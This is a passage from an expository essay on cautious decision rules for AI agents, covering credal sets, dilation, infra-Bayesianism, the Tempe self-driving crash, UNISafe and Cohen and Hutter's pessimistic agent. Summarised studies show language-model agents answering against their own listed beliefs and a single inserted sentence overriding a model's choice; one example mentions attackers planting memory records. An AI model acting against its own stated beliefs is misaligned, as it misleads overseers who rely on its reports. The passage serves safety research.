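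Elga's last candidates let the agent judge its choices as a sequence, or commit to accepting B when it refuses A. He imagines Sally, who cares only about money. If she has refused A, accepting B has the same consequences for her as it would if nobody had offered her A. He concludes that she can't be rationally required to accept B in the first case but free to refuse it in the second.

Chandler (2014), in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, replied that Elga had overlooked some rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chandler, and separately Sahlin and Weirich, identified a kind of rule for credal sets that forbids refusing both bets, and that Elga has acknowledged this. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, also offers a rule that gives the answer Elga wants, but then constructs a harder sequence of choices to repair Elga's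 argument. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue instead that Elga's standards of rationality are too strong, and that an agent with a credal set can make reasonable sequences of decisions even if its rule permits refusing both bets.

A maximin agent can also avoid the problem if it looks ahead and counts its bets together. Once it has accepted A, accepting B raises its lower expectation from −$5 to a certain $5, so it will accept B. If it refuses A, it will refuse B too and gain nothing. It therefore accepts both bets. An agent that uses E-admissibility may still refuse both, even if it looks ahead. It may refuse A because B alone would be worth $10 on average if rain were 80% likely, and then refuse B because B alone would lose $7.50 on average if rain were 10% likely.

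Elga's argument is about perfect rationality, but a designer can accept an agent that isn't perfectly rational. A program can carry out a plan to accept at least one of the bets, whether or not Sally would have a reason to stick to it. The argument does still show that a designer shouldn't let an agent with a credal set evaluate each choice as if it were the only one.

### When looking makes the agent less sure

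Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a fair coin "matches" a folder, meaning that the coin lands heads and the folder is shared, or the coin lands tails and the folder is disposable. The agent has no idea of the probability x that the folder is shared, so x could be anything from 0 to 1. The coin has no connection with the folder. The probability of a match is then

½x + ½(1 − x) = ½,

whatever x is. Every distribution in the agent's credal set agrees on 1/2.

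Now the agent sees the coin land heads. The ticket then pays only if the folder is shared, so the probability of a match is x, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the coin had landed tails, the probability would be 1 − x, which could also be anything from 0 to 1. Seeing either result of the fair coin toss widens the agent's belief from exactly 1/2 to the whole range, an effect called dilation.

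The philosopher Roger White regards dilation as a sign that credal sets are defective. He argues that if an agent knows its belief will be [0, 1] whatever it learns next, its belief should already be [0, 1]. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual answer, that the range leaves out part of the belief. A distribution with x = 0.9 gives a match probability 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails, which average to its original 0.5. The two values also average 0.5 for every other distribution in the set. The agent ends up with different credal sets after heads and after tails, even though both give the range [0, 1] for a match.

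That answer supports the belief, but a maximin agent still acts on the worst case. Before the toss, it values the ticket at 50 cents and would turn down an offer of 40. After the toss, its lower expectation for the ticket is 0, so it would accept 40 cents, or even one cent. An agent that foresaw this would pay to avoid seeing the coin.

An averaging agent never has that problem. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, roughly speaking, free information can't lower the expected value of such an agent's decisions. An agent that uses a set of distributions loses this guarantee, which matters for safety because a cautious agent depends on its checks. A check that reliably reveals whether the folder is shared can't cause dilation, since every distribution that gives both possibilities some probability then agrees on the answer. The risk comes from checks whose meaning depends on something the agent knows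 very little about, such as a warning light that somebody may have wired backwards.

### Learning from almost nothing

An agent that starts out completely ignorant has a worse problem. Suppose its credal set includes every p from 0 to 1, and it finds a directory listing that is ten times as likely for a disposable folder as for a shared one. Each distribution divides its odds of a shared folder by ten. A distribution that started at 0.99 falls to about 0.91, but one that started at 0.999 falls only to about 0.99. For any probability between 0 and 1, some prior in the set leads to it after the update, so the set still runs from 0 to 1. More listings of this kind don't narrow the range. This problem is known as belief inertia.

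An agent that begins with the narrower range of 0.001 to 0.1 does learn. After one such listing, its range is about 0.0001 to 0.011, and a maximin agent still checks. After a second, independent listing, the top of the range falls to about 0.0011. Deleting without checking is then best under every distribution in the set, so all four rules choose it.

Walley accepted that an agent starting from complete ignorance can't learn from evidence, and recommended starting close to complete ignorance instead. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that inertia isn't a problem for a large class of credal sets. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vallinder considers it a quite general problem in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. Another proposal, which nobody has worked out fully, is to discard priors under which the evidence was extremely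 unlikely, much as SafeCommit discards worlds that fit the evidence badly.

In 1996 Walley, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, introduced a method for learning about a bag of marbles whose contents are unknown at first. With two possible outcomes, success and failure, it uses a set of beta distributions, which are a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. Each has a mean t and a strength s, and it affects the estimate as much as s earlier trials with a success rate of t would. After n successes in N trials, the estimated probability of another success is

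(n + st)/(N + s).

Walley fixes s and lets t take every value between 0 and 1. The estimate then ranges from n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s). With s = 2, ten successes in ten trials give a range of 10/12 to 12/12, or [0.83, 1]. In Walley's marble example, which Lee reproduces in software, one red marble in six draws gives [0.125, 0.375].

Before the first trial, the range is 0 to 1, the same as for complete ignorance about the next outcome. Lecture slides from NC State (2022) call the prior set "almost vacuous". The agent can still learn because every prior in the set carries only as much weight as two trials. Under complete ignorance, for any amount of data, the set would also include priors too strong for that data to move far.

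With s = 2, an agent that has seen N old folders, all disposable, assigns a probability between 0 and 2/(N + 2) to the next one being shared. After ten folders, the upper limit is 0.17. A maximin agent deletes without checking only when the limit falls below 0.002, which takes 999 folders. An averaging agent with a flat prior, which is the member of Walley's set with t = 1/2, estimates p at 1/(N + 2) and stops checking after 499. With s = 1, the maximin agent would need only 500 folders, so a designer who uses the method to avoid naming a prior still has to choose s, and that choice affects how long the agent keeps checking.

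The method also relies on accurate records. If records are always correct, a single "disposable" record proves that not every folder is shared. But if each record has a small known probability of being wrong, a thousand "disposable" records can all be treated as mistakes under a prior that gives "every folder is shared" a probability close enough to 1. Walley's set includes priors as close to 1 as necessary, so the upper limit stays at 1 however many records the agent sees.

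Slow learning can make decisions worse. *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which players watch tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Each game has five tosses, and before the last one a player can bet on heads, bet on tails or abstain. A winning bet on heads pays 1 − δ and a losing one costs δ, where δ is a random price between 0 and 1. Betting on tails means taking the other side of that bet. Players remember the tosses from all earlier games.

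In earlier work, Radzvilas and colleagues found that the more the distributions in a player's credal set differed, the more slowly the player updated and the worse it did against a Bayesian player with a flat prior. No decision rule they knew of avoided the problem, and some made it worse. They call this the Ambiguity Dilemma, because a set of widely differing distributions represents ignorance well but leads to poorer decisions. Replacing the update rule with one from Dempster–Shafer theory, another way to represent and combine uncertain evidence, didn't solve it.

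The payoffs help explain the result. If the probability of heads is h, betting on heads is worth h − δ on average and betting on tails is worth δ − h. A player with a single estimate of h therefore always has a bet it considers at least as good as abstaining. A maximin player abstains whenever δ falls inside its range for h. With Walley's model at s = 2, that range is a third wide after four tosses, so if all values of δ are equally likely, the player sits out a third of its first games. After 99 tosses, the range is about 2% wide and the player rarely abstains. The loss occurs mostly in early games, and Radzvilas and colleagues chose the problem to study short-run performance. No bet in the game can lose more than 1 point, so the simulations measure how much a player loses by being cautious when there is no disaster to prevent.

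### Changing plans halfway

Worst-case choice can also lead an agent to abandon its own plan. Suppose someone draws a marble from Ellsberg's urn and will tell the agent whether it is yellow. The agent gets $1 if the marble is yellow and otherwise has to bet $1 on red or blue.

Before the draw, planning to bet on blue is equivalent to holding the "blue or yellow" bet, which has an expected value of 2/3 whatever the urn contains. Planning to bet on red is equivalent to holding the "red or yellow" bet, whose expected value could be as low as 1/3. A maximin agent therefore plans to bet on blue.

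The marble turns out not to be yellow. If the urn has B blue marbles, the probability of red is now 30/(30 + B), which ranges from 1/3 to 1. The probability of blue is B/(30 + B), which ranges from 0 to 2/3. The agent compares the worst cases, 1/3 and 0, and bets on red, even though it had planned to bet on blue if the marble wasn't yellow.

The plan looked safe because blue and yellow marbles offset each other. If the urn had few blue marbles, it had many yellow ones, and yellow paid too. Once the agent learns that the marble isn't yellow, it drops that payoff from its calculation, and a shortage of blue marbles can only hurt it. An agent that chooses this way ends up with "red or yellow" and guarantees itself only 1/3, half of what its original plan guaranteed. If it foresaw the switch, it would pay up to 1/3 of a dollar to have someone enforce the plan. An operator who approves a plan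 because of its worst case can't rely on such an agent to carry it out.

Troffaes cites the philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld's argument against maximin in sequential problems. Some credal sets don't cause reversals, including those with rectangular uncertainty, where the agent can work out the worst case separately at each state. The urn's credal set does cause them, because its blue and yellow marbles must add up to sixty.

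### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents whose hypotheses cannot fully describe the true environment. These agents judge each option by its worst case, and the theory's update rule keeps them from reversing their plans. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues explain the rule and implement a simple version of it in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

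In place of a probability distribution μ, the agent uses a pair (λμ, b), called an affine measure. The number λ scales the distribution, and b is a fixed amount added to every option. The value of a payoff f is

λE_μ[f] + b.

The agent keeps a set of these pairs and ranks each option by its lowest value over the set. If λ = 1 and b = 0 in every pair, that lowest value is the lower expectation of an ordinary credal set.

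When the agent makes an observation, it updates each pair:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

Here L is 1 for every course of events that fits the observation and 0 for the rest, and g is the payoff of each complete course of events. The update has three steps:

1. Keep the part of μ that fits the observation, without scaling it back up to a total of 1.
2. Work out the expected payoff of the part that the observation has ruled out, and add it to b.
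3. Rescale the whole set so that a payoff of 0 in every case is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 in every case is worth 1.

In the urn example, the two branches are "yellow" and "not yellow". The table shows the update for the two extreme urns when the agent learns that the marble isn't yellow.

| Blue marbles in the urn | Weight left on red | Weight left on blue | b, from yellow | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on blue |
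|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The worst value is still 1/3 for betting on red and 2/3 for betting on blue, as it was before the draw. The agent therefore bets on blue, as it planned. The third step changes nothing here because the set already meets both conditions.

The two rows are enough because every other urn lies on the straight line between them. Aryal and colleagues point out that the update, before rescaling, maps straight lines to straight lines, so it creates no new corners. Their program stores only the corner points that can determine the worst case. If the set contains a single distribution, b adds the same amount to every option, so it can't affect the choice, and the update amounts to Bayes' rule.

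The theory also lets an agent average where it has probabilities and take the worst case where it doesn't. Suppose an agent gives 90% weight to a report that p is exactly 0.001 and 10% to a report that p is somewhere between 0.001 and 0.1. Deleting the folder is then worth 0.9 × 0.899 + 0.1 × (−9.1), or about −0.10, and checking is worth about 0.79. If the agent had no weights for the two reports, it would take the worst case over both, which is −9.1 for deleting and 0.7 for checking.

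So far, the implementation covers only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. Aryal and colleagues report that it had lower worst-case regret than classical learners in an uncertain environment. This result is relevant to the costs of caution.

The update makes the agent consistent, but the agent has to know what would have happened in branches that didn't occur, and its state now depends on payoffs as well as evidence. Elga's objection about Sally therefore applies to this update. Two agents with the same evidence about the marble and the same bets available can choose differently, because only one of them would have won a dollar if the marble had been yellow.

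Keeping to a plan also doesn't make it safe. When the agent bets on blue, there may be no blue marbles in the urn. It accepts that possibility because a yellow marble would have been likely in such an urn, and yellow would have paid. This is reasonable with a dollar at stake. If losing meant wiping shared files, a designer would probably want to limit the risk in the branch the agent is actually in, as Zhitnikov and Indelman do for every belief an agent could reach.

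### Why a set of worlds can only shrink

A plausible set avoids both dilation and the reversal of safety judgements if the worlds are static, meaning that the facts they describe don't change while the agent is deciding, and the agent removes a world only when an observation contradicts it. Each observation then leaves the set the same or makes it smaller. An action that was safe in every world of the larger set is safe in every world of the smaller one, so a certified action stays certified. The same is true of a whole plan that is safe in every world, whatever the agent learns along the way. The agent may still switch to a more useful certified action.

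In the coin and folder example, a plausible-set agent starts with four worlds and has two left after it sees heads. The ticket wins in one and loses in the other. The agent had no probabilities, so it never had a belief of exactly 1/2 that could widen, and it also couldn't have known before the toss that 40 cents was a good price for the ticket.

Real systems often fail to meet these conditions. If someone can start using a folder between the check and the deletion, the agent has to put the shared-folder world back in its set. SafeCommit also removes worlds that fit the evidence poorly but don't contradict it. A new log entry can raise a removed world's score enough to bring it back, and deletion may then lose its certificate. If SafeCommit never readmitted worlds, its certificates would be more stable, but it couldn't recover after misleading evidence caused it to remove the true world.

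## What happens in practice when a system settles on one reading

The folder example is invented, and Akewar and Ranjan's agent that acted on the best-supported world failed in a simulator. But in 2018, a related fault in a real self-driving vehicle contributed to a death.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle driven by software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel of the vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software predicted where objects would go.

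The software put each object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The class determined the object's presumed goal. The software normally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. An object in the "other" class had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was. It then used the goal and the object's earlier positions (its tracking history) to work out several possible paths.

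Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. That left it with a single position, which doesn't show which way something is moving.

The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The SUV was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman, who was in the middle of two left-turn lanes and crossing towards the SUV's lane.

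| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not on the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between the left lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the SUV's left |
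| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking or steering than Uber's design allowed. The SUV hit her at 39 mph.

By a rough calculation, the SUV could have stopped in time if the software had predicted her path correctly when it first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the SUV needed about 42 metres to stop, ignoring any delay in the brakes. It was about 50 metres from the point of impact at 2.6 seconds and about 28 metres away at 1.5 seconds.

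The software had two separate faults. It acted on one class at a time, and it discarded evidence when the class changed. An averaging agent applies every observation to every hypothesis, so it keeps all its evidence when a different hypothesis becomes the most likely. The recorded positions would have shown that something was crossing the lanes, whatever it was.

Considering several possible classes for the object would not have been enough by itself. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software's predicted paths for a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object all missed the SUV, so an agent that considered all three would still have judged it safe to drive on. It also needed to consider that the object might be a person crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only while it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian,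 and it never classified the woman as one.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. The company reran the crash data through a September 2018 version and reported that it would have recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before. That version contained other changes too, so the rerun doesn't show how much keeping the history would have helped on its own.

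The NTSB gave a different probable cause, the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The board also blamed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, its weak oversight of operators, and its failure to address the way people stop paying attention to automated systems. Other factors were that the pedestrian, whom the board describes as impaired, crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transport department supervised such tests too little. In one of its findings, the board described the software's failure to classify the pedestrian and predict her path as a limitation whose risk Uber had not managed adequately.

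Uber had also restricted what the software could do in an emergency. To prevent violent braking for false alarms, the software delayed braking for one second after detecting an emergency. If it couldn't prevent a crash, it would not brake at full force to soften it. Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Even with these restrictions, better beliefs about the pedestrian could have made emergency braking unnecessary.

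### Agents that answer too early

A language-model agent can list the possibilities it has not ruled out, so researchers can compare that list with what it does. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, using three open models that take text and images: Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-4B.

In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent has lifted two of them without finding it. It can lift another cup, or name a cup and end the game. Before each action, it writes down which cups could still hide the cylinder. Its instructions are to answer only once the evidence identifies the answer. A guess now would be right half the time, while lifting one more cup would show where the cylinder is.

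The tests used three collections of tasks:

- HiddenGames has seven tasks, including Minesweeper, a search through rooms, and three tabletop puzzles like the one with the cups.
- Pro-Worlds has 15 visual puzzles. The agent sees a large scene through a small window, which it can move up to 35 times before it has to choose from eight or ten answers.
- RoboQuest simulates household jobs in kitchens, such as weighing parcels to find the odd one out.

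In the first two collections, the simulator can calculate the exact probability of each answer from what the agent has seen. Sin and colleagues counted the evidence as sufficient once an answer reached 95%. RoboQuest has no such probabilities, so the agent had to meet all the task's evidence requirements.

On some turns, the evidence was insufficient and the agent's own line still listed several answers. Before any special training, the models answered anyway on 3% to 68% of these turns, depending on the model and the collection. Even at 3% per turn, an agent that needs ten more turns of evidence would answer too early 26% of the time if the turns were independent.

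An agent can answer too early for two reasons. Its list of possible answers may have shrunk to one before the evidence justified it, in which case it behaves like a most-likely-world agent. Or it may pick one answer while its list still contains several. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Tasks | Lists that named one answer while several were possible | Answers given while the list named several |
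|---|---|---|
| Tabletop puzzles | 13–44% | 23–59% |
| Room search and Minesweeper | 37–48% | 22–40% |
| Pro-Worlds | 3–8% | 57–91% |
| RoboQuest | no exact figure | 27–46% |

The first column is a share of lists and the second is a share of answers, so they can't be added together. In Pro-Worlds, the lists seldom shrank too soon, but most answers came while several possibilities were still on the list. On the tabletop puzzles, both problems were common.

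A credal set protects the folder only if the agent also has a suitable decision rule, and the same is true of a list of cups. An agent that lists cups 2 and 4 and then names cup 4 has identified the right worlds but isn't basing its action on the list. Writing the list raised accuracy slightly, by 3.8 percentage points on average.

Sin and colleagues argue that rewarding only the final answer can't teach an agent when to stop looking, because a lucky guess earns as much as an answer that the evidence supports. Two standard training methods that use this kind of reward lowered the models' average accuracy by 1.0 and 5.1 points. Their proposed method instead scores each action against the exact probabilities. Naming cup 4 while two cups are still possible brings a heavy penalty, even if the cylinder is there.

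After this training, the models answered on only 0.1% to 2.2% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and they had listed several answers. Their average accuracy was 42.7%, compared with 25.6% for the original models. They did better because they gathered more evidence before answering. Their lists were not consistently more accurate than before, and neither were their answers at the same level of evidence.

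In another experiment, Sin and colleagues tested whether better lists alone would help. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B with a reward for accurate lists but not for its actions. Accuracy stayed the same in HiddenGames and fell in the other two collections, including a drop from 34.0% to 19.7% in RoboQuest.

Telling an agent to think again had mixed results. The test software rejected each agent's first answer and asked it to check whether it had enough evidence. The software couldn't read the agent's observations, so it did this whether or not the agent needed more evidence. This raised the original models' accuracy by 6 to 11 points in RoboQuest, but by less than 2 points elsewhere. On the tabletop puzzles, these models looked for more evidence in only 2% to 17% of cases and otherwise repeated the same answer.

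The trained agents still made many mistakes. On the tabletop puzzles, when they gave an answer after listing only one possibility, it was right 57% of the time. They also ended 19% of HiddenGames episodes without an answer, compared with 7% for the original models. Most of the trained agents' unanswered episodes were in Minesweeper, where their extra steps seldom added evidence.

All three models are small, with four or eight billion parameters, and a wrong answer in these games does no harm. Larger agents might be less likely to answer early, or behave differently when a mistake would destroy something. The experiments still give good evidence that listing the possibilities and acting on the list are separate skills, since training improved the second without consistently improving the first.

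### Choosing a direction the model reports as blocked

The agents in these games had incomplete information. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that received a complete map before every move. The agent, OpenAI's open language model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a maze on a nine-by-nine grid. The study analysed 200 runs with 3,194 decisions in total.

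Okcu and colleagues also asked the model about its surroundings, for example whether the cell to its left was a wall. In three cases, it correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose that direction anyway. These cases are presented as illustrations and don't show how common the mistake is. The questions were asked outside the run in which the model chose its move, so the model may not have used the same information both times.

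A larger measurement supports the same conclusion. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning, forced it to choose a direction, and asked it six questions about the current state. Its preferred direction changed 682 times, but any of the six answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of those changes. The model switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those cases. So it often changed to a worse move without making any new mistake about the facts in those questions.

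They call the value an agent loses by not taking the best action under its own beliefs the belief–action gap:

gap = (expected value of the best action) − (expected value of the action taken).

In the folder example at p = 0.1, checking is worth 0.7 and deleting is worth −9.1, so an agent that deletes has a gap of 9.8. An agent that knew the truth in advance would delete disposable folders and leave shared ones alone, which is worth 0.9 on average. That is 0.2 more than checking, but this difference is due to missing information and would remain even for an agent that acted perfectly on its beliefs.

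Okcu and colleagues estimated the language model's beliefs from its internal activations and its values from its past moves. The average gap between belief and action was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Its estimated beliefs became less precise after reasoning, so the smaller gap didn't come from more precise beliefs about the maze.

These gap figures are uncertain because the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after. Guessing among the four directions at random would get 25%. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from errors in estimating what the model was trying to do.

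The model's choice was also easy to change. Okcu and colleagues added one sentence to its reasoning, claiming that its second choice was correct. This sentence switched the model's preference 62.5% of the time even when the model had given its eventual move a probability of at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of all cases. If a safety rule exists only as text in a model's reasoning, other text may override it just as easily, which is a reason to enforce the rule in a separate program, as SafeCommit does.

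### Treating unfamiliar predictions as unsafe

Robots often have a program called a safety filter, which replaces a proposed action if it could lead to a failure. But a filter that relies on one learned world model can be wrong when the model is. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated car heading for a forbidden area. The training data contained no examples of a car entering that area. When the car reached the edge, the world model predicted that it would jump to a safe place, so a filter that relied on the model would let the car continue.

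Searching for the safest action can make this worse, because the search favours actions that the model overrates.

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, keeps the single world model and adds a group of networks that each predict the model's next internal state. The networks start from different random settings, so they tend to agree where there was plenty of training data and to differ where there was little. Each one gives a mean and a spread. UNISafe measures their disagreement as

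u = (entropy of the averaged prediction) − (average entropy of the separate predictions),

where entropy measures how spread out a prediction is.

Suppose two networks predict where a block will land, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm. With the kind of entropy Seo and colleagues chose, u is 0 if the means are the same, 0.12 if they are 1 cm apart and 0.67 if they are 4 cm apart. If each network had a standard deviation of 4 cm instead, u would be only 0.12 for means 4 cm apart. A noisy outcome therefore doesn't count as unfamiliar if the networks agree on how noisy it is.

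If u is above a threshold, UNISafe treats the predicted state as a failure, just like a collapsed tower of blocks. It then works backwards to find states from which the robot could no longer avoid a failure, and keeps the robot out of those too. Seo and colleagues set the threshold using recordings kept out of training, so that most steps in familiar situations stay below it. This limits false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee a dangerous step will score above the threshold.

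UNISafe is only partly a plausible-set agent, because one world model still predicts whether an action is safe, and the extra networks can only make the filter reject that prediction. If the extra networks all make the same mistake, the filter accepts it.

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Each method started from 1,000 random positions.

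| Method | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Filter with one world model | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| UNISafe variant that also counts noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the filter that relied on one model, and it succeeded slightly more often. The variant that counted ordinary noise failed a little less often but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

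Another version learned only from successful attempts and treated everything else as unfamiliar. It failed 28% of the time, about as often as the filter that accounted only for the recorded failures. UNISafe did better by using both kinds of information.

The result depends on the threshold. In a test with a simulated car whose training data contained no failures, the filter identified 95% of the unsafe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced this to 43%.

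Seo and colleagues also tried UNISafe on a real robot arm that pulled blocks from a Jenga tower. They replayed 50 sequences of actions that had brought the tower down, and the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the ordinary filter. They say the method doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system, and the world model can be wrong even in situations that count as familiar.

### From test results to deployment

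None of these figures measures how often deployed systems harm someone by settling on one reading. Investigators examined the Tempe crash in detail because somebody died. Uber's records, which the NTSB summarised, list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle. In two of them, the test vehicle hit something. It struck a bent post in a bicycle lane in one, and a parked car in the other after the operator had swerved away from oncoming traffic.

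A list of crashes leaves out the times when the software misread an object and nothing happened, or when the operator took over in time. Without the distance driven, readers also can't calculate a crash rate per mile.

The laboratory tests have the opposite problem, because researchers chose tasks where the evidence was incomplete or the model was likely to be wrong. To estimate the rate of harmful actions in deployment from these tests, an analyst would need to know how often such situations arise there. Suppose an agent answers early in 68% of them and half of those answers do harm. About 0.03% of its actions would be harmful if one in a thousand involved such a situation, and 3.4% would be if one in ten did.

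An operator could measure this directly by logging every decision where the readings not yet ruled out differed on whether the action was safe, including decisions that turned out to be harmless. Each entry would have to record what the system considered possible as well as what it did. The outcome alone doesn't show whether the agent never thought of the shared folder or listed it as a possibility and deleted the files anyway.

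## Whether the true world is in the set

A log can show that a system never considered the shared folder, but only after the files are gone. In the SafeCommit simulation, a plausible-set agent's caution gave no protection when the true world was missing from its set.

The true world can be missing from the set because misleading evidence made the agent drop it, or because the agent never proposed it. Designers have good mathematical tools for limiting the risk that the agent drops the true world, but they mostly have to assume that the agent will propose it.

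### Four ways to build the set

An agent with a prior can rank the worlds by posterior probability and keep the top ones. This works only if the prior gives the true world a nonzero probability. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence, so no evidence can raise a world's probability from zero.

SafeCommit instead sets its threshold by conformal calibration, which uses past cases with known answers. Its simulation used 2,000 such cases. If these and a new case are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 2,001 cases is equally probable, then, ignoring ties, the score of the new case's true world is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that it is no higher than the 1,901st smallest of the old scores is therefore 1,901/2,001, or just over 95%.

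The argument needs no prior, but it does need new cases to resemble the calibration cases. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 5% of the calibration cases involve a planted memory record. The set contains the true world in 57% of those cases and 97% of the others, so its overall coverage is 95%. If attackers then learn about the agent and 40% of new cases involve planted records, coverage falls to 81%, and the calibration data would not reveal the change. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, point out that without further examples, conformal methods can't be used directly on data unlike the calibration data.

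A third option is a confidence region, which keeps every model whose probabilities lie within a margin of error around the measured frequencies. The margin is narrow only where the agent has data. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that work on robust planning often assumes the agent knows the approximate transition probabilities everywhere. To learn them that well, the agent would have to observe every failure state it is supposed to avoid.

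For example, suppose each deletion of a linked folder has the same independent chance of doing harm. After n deletions without harm, the 95% upper limit on that chance is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Getting the limit down to 0.1% takes 2,995 harmless deletions. If the true chance were 1%, the agent would do harm about 30 times in that many deletions. With no deletions, the region runs from 0 to 1, so it certainly contains the true chance but is too wide to certify the deletion as safe.

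Designers of learned systems often use an ensemble, a group of models trained separately, as UNISafe does. If each of five models misses a danger with probability 0.1, all five miss it once in 100,000 cases when their errors are independent, but once in ten when they all make the same errors. If every shared folder in the training data had "shared" in its name, five networks with different random starting points could all learn to rely on that word and classify a shared folder called "results" as disposable.

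Caprio and colleagues vary the assumptions more deliberately, by training Bayesian neural networks with several priors and several models of how the data arise, then treating every mixture of these as possible. They report better performance than with an ordinary ensemble of Bayesian networks in case studies on predicting traffic and controlling an artificial pancreas. But if every starting prior gives a world zero weight, so does every mixture of them.

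| How the agent builds its set | Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable worlds | The prior gives the true world some weight | Nobody thought of symbolic links |
| Conformal calibration | New cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases | Attackers start planting records |
| Confidence region | There is enough data about the action in question | The agent has never deleted a linked folder |
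| Ensemble | The models don't all make the same mistake | Every network learned the same shortcut |

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

An agent that keeps the most probable worlds can have a safety guarantee that lasts its whole lifetime. Cohen and Hutter designed such an agent, which with high probability avoids causing new kinds of disaster, even if nobody has described those disasters in advance.

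The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1. It starts with a prior over a countable list of worlds, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward after any history. At every step it does the following:

1. It updates the posterior of each world and ranks the worlds.
2. It keeps the top worlds until their total posterior exceeds a chosen share β. If the posteriors are 0.60, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03, and β is 95%, it keeps the first three.
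3. It finds the policy with the best worst case, meaning the one whose lowest expected reward over the kept worlds is highest. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones.
4. It either follows that policy or lets a mentor choose the action. The mentor can be a person or a policy already known to be safe.

To decide whether to defer, the agent draws a world and a guess about the mentor's policy at random from its posteriors. It calculates what the mentor would earn in that world and defers if this exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin. It also defers whenever its own worst case is 0. The agent needs a mentor because its pessimism makes it avoid anything unfamiliar, so it wouldn't find better strategies by itself. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of deferring tends to zero. They don't prove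 how quickly either happens.

The safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognise from the history within set limits on time and memory. An example might be "a delete command has followed a link into another directory". Imagine a twin of the true world that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Let w_E be the twin's prior weight. If E hasn't happened yet, then

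P(the agent's own choice ever causes E for the first time) ≤ (1 − β)/w_E.

The proof has four steps:

1. Until E happens, the true world and its twin predict exactly the same data, so the ratio of their posteriors never changes.
2. The posterior of the true world seldom falls far. The chance that it ever drops to 1/k of its prior is at most 1/k, for a reason explained below. The same therefore holds for the twin.
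3. The worlds the agent leaves out have a total posterior below 1 − β. The twin therefore stays in the set as long as its own posterior is at least 1 − β.
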